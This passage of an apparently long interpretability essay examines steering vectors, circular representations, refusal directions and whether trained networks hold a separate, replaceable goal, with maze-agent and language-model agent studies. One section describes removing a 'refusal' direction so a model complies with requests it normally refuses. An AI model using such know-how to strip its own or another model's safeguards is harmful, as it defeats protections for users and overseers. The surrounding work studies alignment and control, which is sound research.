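Wurgaft and colleagues measured the distance between the output probabilities under steering and those the model produces without it. Averaged over the path, this distance was 0.93 for straight lines and 0.34 for the curve. They also started from a natural sequence of outputs and searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent in much the same way as the curve. These results are good evidence that the curve gives better control at that layer, and they suggest one reason ordinary steering vectors can fail even when they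 start and end in the right places.

It is less clear whether the network uses every state on the curve, because the researchers had only seven averages and filled in the rest. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered the same model around a similar circle at layer 2. The output hardly changed near each day but changed rapidly between days, as though the model were switching between seven separate states. The change looked smoother when they steered at layer 28, probably because few layers remain after it to turn a mixture of days into a single day.

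They then looked for anything that the gaps between days might represent, such as the time of day, since late on Monday is close to Tuesday. Mentioning a time moved the activation by at most 6 degrees around the circle, about as far as irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same size in a direction taken from the difference between late and early times changed it by between one and two hours.

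Uncertainty about the day didn't produce activations on the curve between two days either. When a sentence placed a flight "usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation stayed lined up with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle. So some points inside the circle occur naturally, but points on the curve between two days may not. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are discrete, so continuous quantities such as colour could behave differently.

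The model may not use the circle to work out the answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B first adds ordinary numbers. For "six months after August", it computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 into February. By contrast, earlier intervention experiments suggested that language models use a circle to do arithmetic with days.

They used distributed alignment search to find a subspace at layer 18 that holds the sum, then copied its contents between prompts. When they copied from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from "six months after August" into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. Three months and fifteen months after December are both March, but copying from such questions gave different numbers, so the subspace held the sum, not the month.

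At the position where the model gives its answer, the circle appeared reliably only from about layer 22, after the model had already done the addition. Steering around the circle at layer 28 therefore changes how the model expresses an answer it has already found. Someone who took the success of this steering as evidence that the model does arithmetic on a circle would wrongly predict the effect of a change at layer 18.

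### What a successful push allows us to infer

By itself, a steering experiment can establish only that a researcher can change a network's behaviour by intervening at a particular place. This is easy to confuse with the claims that the network represents the relevant concept there and that the network itself uses that representation to choose its behaviour.

One impressive example is not enough to show that a steering vector controls a behavior. The vector should work on new prompts, have a larger effect than other pushes that disturb the model equally, and leave the text usable. Reversing it should usually reverse the effect. The push that made Leela less cautious in chess puzzles is evidence of this kind. Such evidence may be enough for someone who only wants to control a model.

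To show that the network represents a concept, we have to look at its unmodified activations. Their position along v should track the concept on new texts, including texts where the usual wording is misleading. Successful steering is a poor substitute for this test, because near the end of a language model, adding the direction that raises the score of "Yes" will produce more agreement even if nothing at that layer represents agreeableness. Adding a large vector can also mislead, as ablation can, by producing unnatural activations.

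When steering fails, that doesn't show that the model lacks the relevant representation. Bas and Novak gave steered impersonations of public figures an average score of 51 out of 100, but the same model scored 89 when a prompt told it whom to imitate. The model must have had the relevant knowledge, and a single average direction may just have been a bad way to elicit it.

Showing that the network uses the variable requires intervening on its ordinary computation. Removing the variable should damage the behaviour, and replacing its value with the one it takes on another natural input should change the behaviour in the predicted way. The variables in the experiments on sums and months pass this second test well. In the motion and colour networks, by contrast, removing the direction that tracked the motion evidence hardly affected accuracy.

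Feucht and colleagues also tried steering the sum directly. They found patterns that encode numbers in ordinary addition and set them to a new value in questions about months, days and hours. This worked only when they made the patterns ten times as strong as normal. They suggest that these patterns alone may not fully override the rest of the computation. Copying a natural value is more convincing because it shows what the variable does at its usual strength, which we would need to know before trying to replace a network's goal.

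Braun cites Arditi and others (2024) for the claim that language models represent refusal as a direction. If adding a candidate direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, and adding comparable vectors doesn't, we can use that direction to control refusal.

To show that the model represents refusal along the steering vector, we would leave its activations unchanged and check whether they lie further along the vector for requests it refuses than for requests it answers. The test should include harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Otherwise, the vector might only reflect the presence of those words.

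To show that the model uses the direction when it decides whether to refuse, we would remove the direction while the model reads requests it normally refuses. The model should start to comply and otherwise work as before. Copying in the activation's value along the direction from a request the model answers should have a similar effect.

The label "refusal" could still be slightly wrong. The direction might represent the judgement that a request is harmful, which then leads to refusal, rather than the decision to refuse. Most dangerous requests can't distinguish the two because they involve both the judgement and the decision. A better test would use a cooking assistant told not to discuss politics. If removing the direction makes it answer a harmless question about an election, the direction probably controls refusal more generally. If the assistant still declines that question but now answers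 dangerous ones, the direction is more likely to represent harm.

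## Whether a goal is a separate, replaceable part of a network

A satellite navigation program stores a map, runs a route-finder over it and stores the destination separately. Entering a new destination changes the route but not the map or the route-finder. If a trained network were organized this way, modularity, search and steering would all describe it. One module would represent the world, a search would use that representation to make plans, and a stored goal would steer the search. Anyone who could find the goal could replace it without losing the network's abilities.

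### Two kinds of work

The idea that a goal is a separate, replaceable part draws some of its appeal from what a capable system has to do, whatever it is made of. In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that prediction leaves much less freedom than steering. Good predictors with the same information tend to converge because there is only one world to predict, and a system scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened does best by reporting its real probabilities. Systems that are good at steering need not converge, since two equally skilled generals can aim at opposite results.

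Yudkowsky and Soares connect this with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Roughly, a system that pursues some outcomes over others is either inefficient or acts as if it had a probability p for each outcome o and a utility u for how good that outcome is, and chose the action a with the highest value of

Σ p(o | a) u(o)

Suppose the north road leads to the sea with probability 0.9 and to the hills with probability 0.1, and the south road reverses these probabilities. With a utility of 1 for the sea and 0 for the hills, north has an expected utility of 0.9 and south 0.1. Swapping the two utilities makes south the better choice without changing any of the probabilities.

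The goal is fully replaceable in the formula, but the theorem concerns only a system's choices. A network that had memorised "go north" would make the same choice without containing any probabilities or utilities, so a researcher would find nothing to swap. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this and write that real AI systems need not have separate modules for prediction and steering. They add that good prediction requires steering, because a system that has to discover how something works must plan experiments and decide what to think about next.

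### A brain with a built-in teacher

Byrnes's division of the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem is a claim about anatomy, so it could more directly support the view that a goal is a separate, replaceable part. According to an essay on his work in the magazine Asterisk, the Learning Subsystem includes the neocortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum. It builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how well they will work. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It follows rules that evolution mostly fixed, and it sends out the rewards and other signals that the Learning Subsystem learns from.

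Many human motives involve concepts that evolution could not have anticipated. Making a mistake in front of a scientist you admire is painful, but nothing in the brainstem represents "scientist" or "admire". Byrnes proposes that the Learning Subsystem contains circuits called Thought Assessors, each of which learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem. For example, he thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal notices a little danger but is basically safe, as when someone tickles it. A Thought Assessor that learns to predict this response in increasingly complicated situations could eventually connect it to jokes and awkward conversations.

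Some evidence supports the theory. A disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as we would expect if evolution had put many specific rules there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neurons, which send signals to different compartments of a learning centre. But the essay, though sympathetic to the theory, describes it as far from validated in its details.

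Even if Byrnes is right, no single part of the brain holds a goal. He suggests that there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, and the concepts they respond to depend on what each person has learned. Changing an innate reward would presumably change what an animal comes to want over time, but it might not change the plans it already has. The comparison with language models is even weaker, because the program that calculates the loss or reward during training is not part of the finished network. If the network has a goal, it must be somewhere in what training produced.

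### Modules that exchange messages

In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, Thane Ruthenis predicts that training will produce a world model, a set of heuristics that activate in particular contexts, and a planner that does general-purpose search. He thinks researchers should look first at the channels between these parts.

His argument starts with a customer who wants a statue and an artist who needs materials. They could number all the possible statues, as long as each number always referred to the same statue. If there were too many statues to list, they could describe each one by its parts, such as the number of people and each person's expression. Two modules that work together in a network would also need a consistent format. A researcher who learned the format could then read every message that used it. Editing a message should also have few side effects,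 because the channel exists only to pass information from one module to another.

In Ruthenis's account, the planner's goal is not fixed and could vary with the situation. He expects the heuristics to favour incompatible actions, and a coordination mechanism connected to the planner to settle these conflicts. He is particularly hopeful about the world model, since the rest of the network would have to be able to read all of it. The follow-up post *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that a complete understanding of the world model would be enough for robust alignment.

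One commenter doubted that there would be clear modules. He had spent five years reading the source code of a widely used database, and cited a function in it that has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. He argued that twenty years of optimisation had produced this function because the easiest fix is usually to reuse an existing variable. Another commenter replied that 1,500 lines are a small part of the whole program, and that comments in the function divide it into five phases.

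The J-space in Anthropic's Claude models is probably the closest thing to such an interface that researchers have found, since swapping one concept there changed the answers to several kinds of question. It is a weaker match for Ruthenis's hopes about editing, because an edit there can affect many processes at once and still miss one that has its own copy of the content.

### Retargeting the search

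Wentworth's proposal relies on two assumptions. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* describes as the claim that a wide variety of minds will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If it holds, a network may well have a concept close to the one we care about. The second is that the network contains a retargetable search process. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes finding this process and the network's concept for the chosen target, such as what the user intends, then setting that concept as the search's goal.

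If this worked, it would solve the inner alignment problem, which is how to make a trained system pursue the objective its makers chose. The outer problem, choosing a good objective, would remain. Wentworth thinks that in practice researchers would probably have to express the target using several of the network's own concepts, and might have to reset the goal repeatedly during training, while the search was still forming. He would not rely on the method for a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

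In the comments, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah said that the systems we care about probably won't contain retargetable search. When Evan Murphy asked why, Shah replied that the opposite view is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, supported by fairly weak arguments. He added that search takes more computation than heuristics. A system might consider ten plans or even a million and choose the best, but most of the work would be in proposing those plans.

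Picking one plan out of 10¹⁰⁰ takes about 332 bits of narrowing down. If the last step is choosing the best of a million proposed plans, that step accounts for only about 20 bits, and whatever proposed the million must have done the other 312. If we replaced only the goal used in the final choice, we would get the best plan for the new goal from a list drawn up for the old one.

Wentworth answered, as in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It*, that a search process can generate its own heuristics and that these depend mainly on the environment. Shah then distinguished two designs. In one, the whole network is a search with a single permanent goal, so training would be expected to fill it with heuristics for that goal. In the other, search is a subroutine, and the rest of the network determines which problems it receives. Retargeting the subroutine would then not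 be enough, because the important decisions would be which subgoals to set and how to specify them.

Wentworth had the second design in mind, but he expected the search to handle much of the work on subgoals. For example, someone planning to catch a flight has to find their passport and get to the airport, and each of these is a smaller search problem. He would change only the outermost goal, catching the flight, and let the search keep generating the subgoals. Shah found this architecture plausible and saw no strong reason why retargeting would fail on it, but he expected real systems to be much more specialised for their training tasks and to rely less on search.

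Wentworth also thinks that with good enough tools for reading and editing a brain, we could retarget a human's search, while Shah expected that this would not be easy. Wentworth's evidence is that one person's job can include finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderating online debates and writing April Fools' jokes. He concedes that the retargeted person would be very unlike a normal human, because they would pursue their goal single-mindedly, while most people rely on habits most of the time.

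Another commenter used the chess program Stockfish as an example of how skill can depend on a goal. If its goal were to have as many pawns as possible instead of to win, its search would still run, but its rules for judging which moves are likely to win would no longer help, and its table of solved endgames would be useless. A retargeted system might lose to one that still has the goal its heuristics were made for.

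Others replied that a general AI must handle many tasks, so its methods can't be this specialised, and that a retargeted system could pursue human values inefficiently but still well enough. The acceptable level of inefficiency depends on how much competition the system faces. The Sokoban network offers some support to both sides, because it can plan towards any target square but only on a grid.

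### Three edits that can look alike

Suppose an agent seeks cheese in a maze that also contains a gem, and a researcher wants it to go to the gem instead. The researcher could edit the agent's plan so that its route ends at the gem, but if a wall blocks that route, the agent may plan again and head for the cheese. The researcher could also change the agent's representation of the cheese's location to the gem's square. The agent would then find its way around walls to that square, but it would still be looking for cheese, and if the gem moved, it would go to the wrong place. To make the agent follow the gem when it moves, seek gems in new mazes and walk past cheese to reach them, the researcher would have to edit what the agent values.

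All three edits could produce the same path through the first maze, so a demonstration in one maze doesn't show that the edit replaced the goal. A good test would move the gem and the cheese after the edit. In Sokoban, researchers redirected boxes by editing the network's plan, but they did not change which squares the network treated as targets.

### Moving the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a convolutional network with 3.5 million parameters. Other researchers had trained it by reinforcement learning to reach a piece of cheese, which during training was always in the 5×5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes ignored it and headed for the top-right corner.

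The researchers analysed about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them. A simple classifier given three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese, so the choice was not random.

The straight-line distance from the fork in the maze to the cheese helped predict which path the network chose, even after controlling for the number of steps. If the network were comparing the lengths of routes to a fixed goal, only the number of steps should matter. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them. A collection of heuristics would explain the result at least as well as a planner with one stored goal.

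A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid. The researchers inspected them and found 11 that were active around the location of the cheese. They replaced the activations in these 11 channels with ones from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location.

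The most striking edit changed one activation out of 32,768. Setting a single position in channel 55 to +5.5 often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure such edits, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the agent's probabilities of making each correct move along the path:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

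In 13×13 mazes, this probability averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would complete the path without a mistake only about 1.3 per cent of the time, although it could still arrive after a wrong turn.

The edits worked less well in larger mazes and for squares far from the agent's usual path to the top right. Real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any edit did, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese.

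Mini and colleagues describe these as retargetable goal representations. Of the three edits, they made the one that changes the target's perceived location. When they copied in activations from a maze with cheese far from the top-right region, the agent ignored this illusory cheese, much as it often ignored real cheese there. The edit had not changed how the agent chose between the cheese and the corner.

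They also tried to change the strength of each attraction with steering vectors. They computed a "cheese vector" by taking the network's activations on a maze with cheese and subtracting its activations on the same maze without cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. If the vector represented how much the agent valued cheese, adding it should have made some difference. Subtracting it often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, as we would expect if the vector represented the cheese's presence.

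Adding a second vector, for the top-right corner, worked, but subtracting it did not. This vector was calculated using a copy of the maze whose open squares reached further towards the corner, so it may have changed the network's perception of the layout instead of its attraction to the corner.

### When resemblance to the goal attracts an agent

Some agents are designed to take a goal as a separate input. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a description of the state it should reach along with its observations. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) proposes that such agents learn an internal reward based on how similar their representations of a place and the goal are.

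In one experiment, researchers started the agent close to the goal at various stages of training. It went to the nearest area whose representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led directly to the goal. In another, they made a patch of the environment match the goal's representation, and the agent often took a detour through the patch even when it later reached the real goal. It also took routes around areas with low similarity to the goal.

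This is closer to changing what an agent values, since the edit affects which places attract it. But we could also say that the researchers made the patch look like the goal, and so again changed what the agent perceived. The experiment does show that an agent's behaviour can depart from the contents of its goal slot. It doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a replaceable goal, because the goal was an input from the start.

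### Goals in language-model agents

A language-model agent usually receives its goal in the prompt, so anyone can change its task by writing a different prompt. It is harder to tell whether the model stores that goal in a separate part of its network, and whether anything besides the goal steers it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied both questions in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a complete grid as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time.

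When the model needed a key to open a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded in all 100 trials. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of trials. Of its few mistaken moves, 75 per cent brought it closer to the key, but in an open grid about half of all moves bring an agent closer to any given square. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that it had learned from text about games that keys lead to progress. If so, the goal in the prompt competes with associations in the weights, and those associations would remain if the goal were replaced.

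The researchers also trained small neural networks as probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. The probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly and located the goal to within two squares on average. The model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed grid 82.5 per cent of the time, averaged over grid sizes, and for the real grid about 87 per cent of the time. The reconstruction therefore explained the moves less well than the input did, which weakens the case that the model acts on an internal map.

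Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent would have been correct on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues take this as a sign that many failures came from a faulty map, not from a lack of direction towards the goal. A comparison with randomly wrong maps would help test this, because two of the four possible moves are often optimal in an open grid, so some mistaken moves would be correct on those maps by chance.

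Patching in activations from a grid with the goal or the agent in a different place changed the model's moves only when every layer was patched at once, either at the tokens for the grid or at the last token before the move. Patching a single layer at the positions where the probes had worked did not change the moves.

Patching every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as showing the model a different grid, and patching every layer at the last token replaces most of the computation that produces the answer, so neither method isolates a stored goal. The researchers describe these tests as preliminary, and more precise ones may do better. But even a successful patch would have changed only the goal's location.

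*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate what the same model believes from what it values. The researchers recorded 3,194 moves in 200 attempts at one 9×9 grid with a key and a door. They used probes to estimate the model's beliefs about its position, the key and the door. To infer its values, they fitted a function g that maps the activations associated with a state to a number, assuming that the probability of a move is proportional to exp(g) for the state it leads to.

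They then measured how much value each move lost compared with the best move under the estimated beliefs. Suppose the probe gives a 60 per cent chance that the agent is at square A and a 40 per cent chance that it is at B. Going left is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, while going right is worth 0 from A and 1 from B. On average, left is worth 1.2 and right 0.4, so an agent that goes right has a belief–action gap of 0.8. If it knew its position before choosing, it could expect 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so uncertainty about its position accounts for a further loss of 0.4.

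The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to answer immediately and 0.268 after it had reasoned in writing. The model's position was harder to decode after reasoning, with the probe's accuracy on new states falling from 34.8 to 13.1 per cent. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the moves more consistent with the model's beliefs and values without making those beliefs more precise.

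The inferred values are the weak point in this account. They predicted the model's moves in new states only 29.2 per cent of the time before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after it. Random guessing among the four moves would be right 25 per cent of the time. A large gap before reasoning might therefore mean that the model acted against its values, or only that the researchers had not found them. The same method worked substantially better on the moves of a perfect planner, so the activations contain enough information for a useful value function, but the model's own choices don't follow a value function of this simple form very closely.

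When the researchers transplanted part of the reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move tended to follow the transplanted text. Editing activations during the reasoning gave them only limited control. But in 753 decisions where the reasoning stated a choice explicitly, the model's preferred move had almost always settled before the statement, typically 523 tokens earlier. Replacing the reasoning changes how the agent reaches its next move but leaves the task in the prompt unchanged.

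Some neurons seem to represent value more directly. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of "value neurons" whose activations predict the expected value of a model's current state, and "dopamine neurons" that predict errors in those expectations at each step of its reasoning. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is a forecast of future reward, and it does not determine what counts as reward. Editing these neurons might therefore change what a model does without changing its goal, just as a chess player who became more confident about a position might choose a different move but would still want to win.
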